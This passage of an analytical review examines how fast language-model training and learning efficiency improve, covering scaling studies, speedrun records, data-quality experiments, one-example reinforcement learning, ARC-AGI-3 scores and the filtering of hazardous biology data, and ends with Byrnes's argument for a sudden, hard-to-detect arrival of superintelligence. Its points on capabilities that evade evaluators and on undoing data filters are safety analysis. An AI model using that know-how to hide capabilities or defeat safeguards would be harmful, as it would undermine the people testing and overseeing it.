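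Multiplied together, these savings come to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, since the 2023 runs used at least 10,000 times as much compute. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold.

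A developer who trained only small models would have seen much less progress. At 10^16 operations, the total saving was perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law (a doubling every two years) would give over a decade.

The rate also depends on the reference method. In a mixture-of-experts transformer, each token passes through only part of the network, which makes training about twice as efficient as in an ordinary transformer at any scale. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no progress over ordinary transformers after the initial twofold gain, but it improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage over LSTMs grows with scale and developers keep making the models larger. Measured efficiency can therefore keep rising steadily even if nobody invents a new method.

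Tadepalli used the earlier total to calculate that progress independent of scale was only about 9% a year. Other estimates can't separate this progress from progress that depends on scale. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that Meta's Llama models improved fivefold a year, with an interval from twofold to tenfold. It assumes the same rate at every scale because there was too little data to test for a difference.

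This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to spot breakthroughs in small experiments. The transformer was probably the most important change of the period, yet at the easier target it appeared to make training only eight times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might even do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale.

### A contest with fixed text and model size

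Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) instead uses records from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024 and inspired the Slowrun. Entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips. The fastest to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text wins. Every record comes with its code and training curves, so researchers can work out how much compute an entrant used.

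The total saving is roughly 30-fold, which Gundlach converts to 1.6-fold a year. Nearly all of it came from using fewer operations. Faster software and better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold. Gundlach had the AI model Claude classify the changes, then spot-checked the results. By that classification, changes to the network's design helped more than any other kind.

The yearly rate depends on the period chosen. Gundlach counts seven years, from GPT-2's release in 2019, because the contest's starting point is a GPT-2-style model. But the entries date only from 2024 onwards, and a 30-fold saving over two years would be about 5.5-fold a year. The lower, seven-year rate is a better guide to the field's long-run pace if entrants mostly added techniques that other researchers had published since 2019. It is too low if entrants invented many of the techniques themselves.

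Some of the savings may also be specific to this contest. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the techniques are unlikely to scale. However, the savings look similar in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so at least some of them carry over to a larger model.

Gundlach's earlier experiments implied almost the same rate, 1.58-fold a year, for models trained with about 10^18 operations. The two studies agree less closely for 2019 to 2023, the years they both cover. The earlier work predicts a total saving of 2.85-fold over that period, while the speedrun implies 6.77-fold.

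### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | Compute saving per year | Held fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) | Loss on Wikipedia and news text | Pretraining methods and text |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 scale | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Loss and training text | Network design, training settings, split between parameters and data |
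| Mertens and colleagues | 2023–2024 | 3.4-fold | Exam score and developer | Methods and text shared across the field |
| Scher | 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | Score on an index of tests | Everything, including post-training |
| Ho's 2026 review | Recent years | 10-fold (2 to 50), a best guess | General capability | Everything, including post-training |
| Gundlach, speedrun | 2019–2026 | 1.6-fold | Loss, training text and model size | Network design and training settings |

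The lowest figures for efficiency gains come from studies that keep the training text fixed and measure loss, and the highest come from the test scores of models whose developers could change anything, including the text. A developer can choose training text that resembles the tests, which may raise scores much faster than it lowers loss on ordinary writing.

Distillation can also make a model seem to have taken less compute to develop than it did. Ho cites DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That 3% doesn't include the compute used to train BERT. However, Ho notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

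Ho's guess of tenfold a year includes post-training, which most other estimates barely cover because few developers publish how much compute they spend on it. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and maths tests. But the guess is hard to reconcile with how little the networks have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs, yet they came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the newer model would be about a million times as efficient. Ho thinks better data and the growing advantage of some methods at scale help to explain this, but isn't sure they are enough to account for it.

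### Better text or better methods?

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that researchers have credited algorithms with gains that came from better data. Millidge compares Llama 2 with the newer Qwen3, which has a nearly identical design but performs far better. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of artificial maths problems, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests.

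Millidge offered little detailed evidence, but proposed training old and new model designs on old and new text, with the same compute, to see which change helps more. Patel and Han (2026) ran a version of this experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published training recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText, a set of pages linked by Reddit users, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

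Researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Replacing 2019's text with 2025's cut the compute needed 12-fold, or 1.51-fold a year. Updating the recipe over the same period cut it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold a year. Doing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. If the two savings had multiplied, the total would have been 44-fold, so they overlap a good deal when measured in compute.

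The result depends on what the tests measure. The Pile, a collection that includes biomedical papers, patents, legal opinions and code, did worse than OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests mostly use ordinary web English, and much of the Pile doesn't help with that. The biomedical papers might help a lot on a biology test, so a general score could hide progress in the fields that worry safety researchers.

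Patel and Han also warn that filtering may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They think better methods contributed mainly by making huge training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. Their results therefore support Millidge's view for small models on general tests but don't settle the question for frontier models.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* (2026), Byrnes similarly estimates that changes to the core learning method, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The estimate is rough and based largely on the work of Gundlach and colleagues. Byrnes wrote the post quickly and says he has no experience training language models.

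As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, whose creator, Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2's performance for $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware could account for 6-fold, better learning methods for 5-fold, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5-fold and better training text for 8-fold. These figures multiply to 600, but he chose them to show that his account is possible and didn't measure them separately.

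Byrnes also disputes a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency now improves about fourfold a year. He suspects that some of this improvement is double-counted. Suppose a company buys more chips, its software then uses them less effectively, and engineers restore the original effectiveness. The engineers may count the fix as algorithmic progress, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips would count the same gain twice by adding that progress.

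Gundlach thinks how developers use their text matters more than its quality. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of filtered educational text. Karpathy says GPT-2 processed about 100 billion. Better text may not explain all of this three- to fourfold saving, because OpenAI probably trained on about 10 billion tokens ten times and didn't yet have the Chinchilla law to balance model size against data. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with more text of the same quality and a better balance.

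The formulas for rereading allow a rough check of this argument. Under the 2023 formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, ten passes over the same text are equivalent to one pass over about 7.8 times as much fresh text. The law from Qin and colleagues, extended to a model of GPT-2's size, gives about 5 times as much. Avoiding repetition would explain only a factor of 1.3 to 2. The rest of the saving must come from a better-balanced model, better text or other improvements in training. Gundlach estimates a 2- to 4-fold gain from text quality over the period, with the amount of text held fixed.

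These accounts disagree less than they appear to. Millidge, Patel and Han, Byrnes, and Gundlach all find that a substantial part of the progress came from better data or better use of it. Patel and Han (3.7-fold) and Byrnes (at most tenfold) also agree that core methods improved slowly. The speedrun's 30-fold saving is the exception, perhaps because its entrants spent two years tuning one small model for one target.

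The cause matters because a new learning method could improve training in every field at once, while a collection of maths problems helps mainly with maths. There is also a limit to how much developers can gain from better web filtering, since most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same fixed archive of web pages.

### Falling prices are a separate trend

The cost of running a trained model at a given level of quality has also fallen quickly. Byrnes cites an estimate by Gundlach and others that it falls about threefold a year, excluding the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. This happens to match the best-known estimate for training. Tadepalli combines the two kinds of measurement because they agree, but notes that the estimate for running costs comes from two benchmarks and a small group of open models over a short period.

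Byrnes thinks the agreement is a coincidence. In his view, running costs fall mainly because developers distil better and better large models into small ones. The small models improve as the large models do, even if nobody finds a more efficient way to train the large ones.

Prices can fall while sample efficiency gets worse, for example when developers train small models on extra text. A sharp drop in price may mean that more people can afford a capability, but it is poor evidence that sample efficiency has improved.

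### Has data efficiency itself improved?

None of these series isolates data efficiency in frontier language models with text quality and compute both held fixed. Some come close, but their results differ.

In principle, the formula with a time term directly measures how fast training is getting more efficient, with separate rates for data and parameters. In the published fit, b is 0.038 and β is 0.030, so the value of a token grows by a factor of e^(0.038/0.030), or about 3.5, each year. The value of a parameter hardly changes. Taken literally, this means that almost all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 came from better data efficiency.

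That reading is unsafe. Ho and colleagues could estimate the combined saving far more reliably than the separate savings in data and parameters, because fits that gave a higher rate for one gave a lower rate for the other. Ho's later review says that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes attributed most of the saving to parameters. The method also can't separate the effect of better text from that of better learning. The estimates depend on how data is counted, too. Counting every token a model read, including repeats, cut the estimated halving time for compute from 6.1 months to 3.0.

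Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a similar analysis of image recognition, reached the opposite conclusion. It attributes more than 75% of the progress to better use of compute and only a minority to better use of data.

Patel and Han changed only the method and kept the text the same, which is the comparison proposed earlier. They found a saving of 1.24-fold a year in compute, not in data. Even if the whole saving came from learning more from each token, the data multiplier would be only 3.7 after six years.

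The speedrun comes closer to measuring how efficiently training uses data. The contest keeps the number of parameters almost fixed, so entrants can cut compute substantially only by training on fewer tokens or doing less computation per token. The 30-fold saving in compute suggests a large saving in tokens too, which Gundlach estimates at up to 1.6-fold a year. But the entrants were trying to save time and had plenty of text, so they had no reason to use methods that save data but need more compute.

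The Slowrun tests those methods, but turning the tenfold saving that Q Labs reported into a yearly rate would be misleading, because the first entrants could combine techniques that researchers already knew. The contest is also too new to show how fast the possible saving is growing.

The longest direct record of sample efficiency comes from systems that learn by trial and error. Dorner (2021), as summarised by Ho and colleagues, measured how much experience the best systems needed to reach fixed scores on Atari games and simulated physics tasks. Their sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 18 months, which is a 1.6-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Better training text can't explain these gains, because each system generates its own experience in the same simulated world. Extra computation may explain part of them, since some came from systems that learn a model of their environment, which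 takes more computation.

For language models, the studies that hold the text fixed suggest that data efficiency has improved by at most about 1.2- to 1.6-fold a year, measured at small scale. Even so, training datasets have grown by an average of 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Closing the 150,000-fold gap between the text a frontier model trains on and the words an adult has taken in would take about 25 years at the speedrun's rate of 1.6-fold a year, and about 55 years at 1.24-fold. These figures aren't forecasts, but they show how slow the measured trend is. A new method that cut the data needed tenfold without extra compute would equal about five years of progress at the speedrun's rate, and it should be easy to notice if the saving appeared in small models. But all these measurements use published methods, so they wouldn't capture an advance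 that a laboratory kept secret.

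## Do trained models learn new skills from fewer examples?

Those rates all describe pretraining, but a trained model can still learn new skills. This later learning may matter more for dangerous skills, because many of them have little public data. In laboratory work, for example, people who know the most sensitive details have good reason not to publish them. A model could still learn such a skill by practising for rewards, training on a small set of expert examples (fine-tuning) or reading about it in its prompt. A shortage of public data gives less protection when a model needs fewer examples.

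### How much a model can learn from one attempt

By one measure, reinforcement learning looks very slow. In a calculation for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares the most information a model could gain from each token it processes. Picking one token out of GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, or about 11 bits after accounting for some tokens being much more common than others. After training on trillions of tokens, a model can also predict a lot from the context, so each new token late in pretraining provides only about 3 bits.

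A model that practises maths by trial and reward has to write out a whole solution, and then learns only whether the answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. The first version of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on each competition problem, and the next version used 23,000. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, each token yields no more than a ten-thousandth of a bit. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, so each token yields at most a millionth of a bit. Pretraining on the same number of tokens could supply about 3 million times as much information.

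A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1% or 99% it carries 0.08. Developers make up for this by having the model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times. But a thousand attempts can supply at most a thousand bits, about as much as 250 words of pretraining text. If each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model has to generate ten million tokens to get them.

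Ord stresses that these are upper limits. A model may learn less than the maximum from either source, and graded marks can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a solution worked helps more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The calculation also measures information per unit of computation, not how many different problems a model needs.

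Ord suspects that the main drawback of reinforcement learning is a loss of breadth. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so GPT-3 and GPT-4 had many abilities that their makers discovered only after release. Reinforcement learning may make a model very good at the tasks it trains on and do little for anything else. That would be fairly reassuring for safety, since models would seldom become dangerous in fields where nobody had trained them.

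### One problem, two million attempts

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict the idea that models learn slowly. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score.

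The model tried the one problem 1,024 times per training step for up to 2,000 steps, which is at most about two million attempts. The method therefore used almost no data but a lot of computation.

The researchers looked most closely at a problem about the wind pressure on a sail. They trained the model towards the answer 12.8, which was slightly wrong. Before training, the model already gave the more accurate answer, 12.7, in 58% of its attempts. The table shows how much of the gain they could get in other ways.

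| What the model received | MATH500 | Average of six maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| The sail problem as an example in its prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for any readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Training on the sail problem, with a reward for the right answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Training on 1,209 problems, with a reward for right answers | 73.6% | 35.9% |

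Most of the improvement came from the model learning to put its final answer in the box that the marking program checked, which the original model often failed to do. Rewarding it for any readable answer, right or wrong, produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. Training it towards an absurd answer, 929,725, still raised its MATH500 score to 64.4%. A version of the model that already followed instructions well gained only about one point from training on the sail problem.

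Formatting doesn't explain everything, though, because rewarding right answers added another 7 points on MATH500. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that had already learned from a larger model to reason at length. Its average score rose from 37.4% to 44.3% after training on one problem, 47.9% on 16 and 49.1% on 1,209, so 16 problems gave about 90% of the gain from all 1,209.

Other researchers report similar reductions in training data. *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026) also cut the training set to 16 problems and got competitive results. In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed a single problem to improve reasoning in several subjects. Training on it worked better than training on larger datasets.

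*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) instead fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from Google's Gemini. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions was not substantially better. The paper concludes that the pretrained model must already have been able to reason. That is reasonable, but Gemini had learned from far more data before it produced the solutions. The paper also leaves open whether a model trained on 1,000 examples could match one trained on 800 times as many.

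*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that little new was learned. In one experiment, training adjusted only 196 numbers in a model with 7 billion parameters, and the model kept 87% of its improvement on six difficult maths tests. If each number takes up 16 bits, the whole change takes up about 3,100 bits, which is about as much information as a thousand tokens of text by Ord's figure of 3 bits per token. That is too little to hold much new mathematical knowledge, but it may be enough to make a model use methods it has already learned. This would also explain how reinforcement learning can work so well while supplying so few bits.

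### Drawing out a skill or teaching a new one

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) distinguishes training that expands a model's capability boundary from training that improves its efficiency. It defines the boundary as the set of problems the model would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if it adds a problem to that set, and improves efficiency if it only makes the model more reliable on problems already in the set.

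Researchers give the original and the trained model the same number of attempts at each problem and count how many problems each solves at least once. If the original catches up as the number of attempts grows, training probably drew out a skill the original already had. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. Reasoning models did much better on their first attempt, but the models they were built from often caught up when given enough attempts.

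*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found both patterns in a task that required models to combine information from the prompt with information in their memory. When a model had already mastered each part separately, reinforcement learning gave it an advantage that persisted up to 512 attempts, which suggests a new skill. The advantage disappeared by 32 attempts when the model hadn't mastered the parts.

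Qu tested how much a model has to know beforehand. The task used five-digit strings and two operations: moving every digit one place to the left (with the first going to the end), and adding three to the first digit. The test problems required two to four operations in a row. Qu gave small models different preparation and then the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only when every step was right. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

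| Preparation | Success before reinforcement learning | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| One operation, then 300 examples combining both | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| Both operations, never combined | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations, then 100 examples combining them | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both operations, then 300 examples combining them | 75.1% | 98.8% |

The model could perform both operations perfectly, but it never produced a correct solution, so it never got a reward to learn from. After fine-tuning on a hundred examples, it succeeded occasionally, which was enough for reinforcement learning to teach it the skill. A small amount of fine-tuning data can therefore determine whether a model learns a skill at all.

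The result for another model, Gemma-3-1B, is more worrying for anyone who tests models for dangerous capabilities. After learning both operations but no combinations of them, it failed all 150 test problems, with 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it succeeded 48% of the time. Qu later found that the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning, which was enough for learning to start. An evaluator using only the test problems would have seen no sign of the ability at that point.

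These were toy tasks and very small models, but the results suggest why the studies disagree: models that already solve a problem some of the time become reliable at it, models that know the parts may learn to combine them, and models that lack a part usually learn nothing. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning can help create abilities when the reward is combined with search, interaction or new information. For example, a model that can run real experiments could discover things that weren't in its training text.

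Drawing out a skill that a model already has can be dangerous too. If a model designs a working cyberattack once in a thousand attempts, training that makes it succeed half the time may teach it nothing new, but would make it far more useful to an attacker. Evaluators have a chance of finding such a skill in advance by letting the model try many times or by fine-tuning it on a few examples, but they can't find a skill that the model hasn't learned yet.

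### Practising in a learned world

Some systems need less real experience because they also practise on simulated experience. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, learns to predict the results of its actions. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions and simulates what would follow, running more simulations for the most promising ones. It also revisits old games with its improved predictions, so it learns from the same moves again. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human score on 15, and its median score across the games was 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and a person scores 1.

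Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then practised inside that simulation without playing the real game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes thousands of decisions in sequence, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to learn to do it from recordings alone. It did much better than earlier systems trained on 100 times as much data. It also learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions when only 100 of the 2,500 hours included mouse and keyboard records.

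Language models mostly learn from real attempts, without a learned simulator. They hardly need one in maths and programming, where a computer can easily check an answer or run a program. A simulator would save more time and money in fields where each real trial is slow or expensive, including most experimental science. But training one requires data. The recordings used to train Dreamer 4 amount to more than a year of full-time play, and comparable records of hazardous laboratory work would be hard to obtain.

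### Learning an unfamiliar game

In-context learning depends on both what a model already knows and what it has just seen. The ARC-AGI tests measure in-context learning with puzzles that need little outside knowledge. In the first two versions, the model sees a few worked examples of a pattern in coloured grids and must apply it to a new grid. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, currently lists top scores of 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

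ARC-AGI-3 is harder because it puts the player in a simple video game without explaining the rules or the goal. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all the games, while frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026. The score depends partly on how many actions a player takes, so it measures how much experience the player needs.

For ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 458 members of the public played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to *Schema* (2026), the penalty for exceeding the baseline is quadratic, so a model that takes twice the baseline number of actions gets a quarter of the credit.

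By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored as high as 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at its highest reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is a median that leaves out everyone who got stuck, so it is harder to beat than a median of all players would be. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of the 342 games they started.

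The best models seem either to fail to work out a game's rules or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

The rise from below 1% to 99.9% in six months exaggerates how much the models' ability to learn improved. In the standard test set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7%. It reached 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The gap has persisted in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one.

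Earlier models were also better at learning than their scores showed. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's verified score was 7.78%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised scores further without changing any weights. Their software has a model write a game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% this way, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%.

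Those results are for the public games, where models tend to score higher, and Zeng and colleagues reran games that went badly and kept the better result. Even so, the 7.78% badly understated how efficiently the model could learn. For in-context learning, the surrounding software can matter as much as the model.

The comparison with people also has limits. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. The public games had been available for months before GPT-6 came out, so developers could have trained on similar ones. Running GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games cost almost $19,000, or about $340 a game, while human participants cost about $13 a game before bonuses. The action count starts when the game does, so it excludes both the trillions of tokens a model has read and an adult player's earlier life.

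Not all models have become good at this. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A model can be good at learning a pattern from a few worked examples and still be bad at learning by exploring.

Still, the best models now learn some unfamiliar tasks with no more interaction than people need. This is some evidence against Ord's suggestion that reinforcement learning would mainly produce narrow skills. Such learning also means a model might become competent at a dangerous task during use, without being trained on it, if it can explore the task and see the results.

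### What spending on experts tells us

Developers buy large numbers of expert examples to teach models professional skills. They would have little reason to do so if models picked up those skills as quickly as they pick up these games. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that the companies supplying such data earn billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions. Hundreds of experts work on each skill, writing example answers, explaining their reasoning and drawing up marking guides. The skills can be very specific, such as turning old files into polished Word documents.

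Patel's explanation fits Qu's experiment. Reinforcement learning works only if the model already has some chance of finding a correct solution. If Patel is right, the experts' examples give the model that chance, and practice then makes it reliable.

Spending is a poor measure of how many examples a model needs. A company can spread the cost of teaching a skill over billions of conversations, as Patel notes, so it may be willing to pay for thousands of examples to gain a little reliability. Spending also rises when developers teach more skills. Judging by the industry's revenue, models probably still learn professional work inefficiently, but we can't tell from revenue whether they are getting better at it. To find out, we would need to measure each year how many expert hours it takes to bring a model to the same standard in a new skill.

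There is little public evidence of a trend in reinforcement learning either. In an online discussion after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said there wasn't great evidence of recent substantial improvements in the algorithms. Many papers claim large gains, but it is hard to be confident in them. Greenblatt still thought AI companies had probably made substantial progress, because they have strong incentives to and don't publish the figures. He also expected smarter models to learn from fewer samples, and some improvements in pretraining to carry over. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better than its predecessor, but he couldn't tell how much of the difference came from better reinforcement learning.

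Later work hasn't filled this gap. The one-problem studies show how little data can be enough, but only at one point in time, for one kind of task, and mostly for skills the model already had. ARC-AGI-3 provides scores over time, but it measures learning without training, and much of the rise in scores comes from changes in the test software.

### Leaving hazardous material out

Developers can deliberately create a shortage of data by removing hazardous material before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) did this by filtering out text on biology that could help someone cause harm. The resulting models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well as models trained on unfiltered data on unrelated tasks. The protection also held up well against further training on up to 300 million tokens about the missing subject. But the models could still use the information if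 it appeared in their prompt.

Qu's experiment suggests why filtering might also remain effective against reinforcement learning. Models that knew only one of the two operations gained nothing from practice alone. But when they also had 300 examples combining the operations, two of the three models went from a success rate near zero to between 17% and 23%, and the third reached 40%. Filtering seems to increase the amount of data a model needs to learn the skill, without making it impossible to learn.

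Better sample efficiency would lower that amount again. Suppose a filter removes 99% of the text on a hazardous subject, and a new training method has a data multiplier of 100 on that subject. The model would then learn as much from the remaining 1% as it used to learn from the whole collection. In general, if a filter leaves a fraction f of the material, a multiplier of 1/f cancels its effect. This is a simplification, because a model can't learn a fact that is missing from the remaining text unless it can work it out from related science. Multipliers measured on web text also may not apply to the hazardous subject.

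The same arithmetic applies to people who try to restore the missing knowledge. If a model became ten times more data-efficient at fine-tuning, they would need 30 million tokens instead of the 300 million needed now, and many more people could assemble that many. Filtering offers even less protection against someone who already has the relevant documents and can paste them into a prompt, particularly as models get better at learning from prompts. A developer who relies on filtering would therefore have to retest it whenever learning methods improve, even if the filter and the training text stayed the same.

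## Would a large gain in data efficiency cause a sudden jump in capability?

Retesting protects people only if learning methods improve slowly enough for someone to notice. But some researchers expect a sudden improvement, because a developer who found a much better learning method would already have everything else needed to use it.

### Data and chips already in place

The pace of data centre construction usually limits AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. But a more data-efficient learning method is software, so a laboratory could use it in its next training run with the text and chips it already has. The resulting model might be ready within months.

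*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the final training run of the largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If the work divided perfectly among them, it could complete the same computation in about 21 hours. A developer whose method got far more out of a run of that size could therefore repeat it every day.

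### A data saving in years of growth

One way to judge a gain in data efficiency is by how long ordinary growth in compute would take to have the same effect. At fivefold a year, compute grows tenfold in log 10/log 5 = 1.4 years. A tenfold data saving that needs no extra computation has the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, so it is equivalent to about 1.4 years of growth. A thousandfold saving of the same kind is equivalent to 4.3 years.

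Most known methods do need extra computation. If a method needs m times less data but k times as much compute for each parameter and token, the net gain is m/k, which is worth log(m/k)/log 5 years:

| Data saving (m) | No extra compute | Twice the compute | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.4 years | 1.0 | 0 | −1.4 |
| 100-fold | 2.9 years | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0 |
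| 1,000-fold | 4.3 years | 3.9 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

A negative figure means that the developer would do better with ordinary training on more text. In an extreme case, the NanoGPT Slowrun's tenfold saving in text took roughly 90 to 900 times as much compute as ordinary training on ten times the text, a setback of 2.8 to 4.2 years.

The table assumes that developers can get more text to match their extra chips. At the 3% annual growth that Kim and colleagues cite, the amount of web text would take 78 years to grow tenfold. Once good text runs out, extra chips help little with ordinary training, so a method that saves data becomes attractive even if it needs much more compute. But progress would already have slowed by then, and such a method might only return it to the earlier trend rather than cause a jump.

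Better methods also raise effective compute every year, so the same gain is smaller relative to overall AI progress. In the discussion of a post by Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt described a huge jump as at least two years of overall progress, or perhaps 400 times the effective compute, which implies 20-fold growth a year. At that rate, a free tenfold saving equals about nine months of progress, and a free thousandfold saving equals 2.3 years. Greenblatt thought there was about a 10% chance of a jump of at least two years before AI could fully automate AI research.

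### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

The post that Greenblatt was answering argues for something much more extreme. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a small group to build artificial superintelligence with little hardware and almost no warning. By superintelligence he means AI that can figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument has four main premises:

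1. Language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers add to them.
2. A much more powerful and fairly simple kind of learning algorithm exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.
3. This algorithm needs very little computation, even for training.
4. Once it does anything impressive, little further research will be needed to reach superintelligence.

Byrnes doesn't defend the premise about language models in the post, and says that we should find out fairly soon whether it is true. He cites the human brain as evidence that a better algorithm exists. He describes the cortex as a more or less uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building it have to fit in a small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet humans used the same design to invent farming, science and rockets,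 which evolution had not prepared it for.

The premise about computation rests on the earlier guess that one gaming graphics chip could be enough to train human-level AI. Byrnes puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10^25 operations, and a thousandth of that is about 2×10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use around ten H100s and finish a training run in a couple of weeks.

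For the last premise, Byrnes compares the new algorithm with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but making it far better than people took little more. Language models quickly reach roughly human level by imitating text, then struggle to go beyond what people know. A system that couldn't imitate text would have to work everything out for itself. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do something language models can't, its developers would be nearly finished, with an estimated 0 to 30 person-years of research left, spread over at most two years. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of fast progress with language models, covering the same range of abilities takes millions of person-years of research.

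This version of the argument depends more on existing chips than on existing text, because Byrnes doesn't expect the new algorithm to get its abilities from a training corpus. He expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems as soon as anyone knows how to build one.

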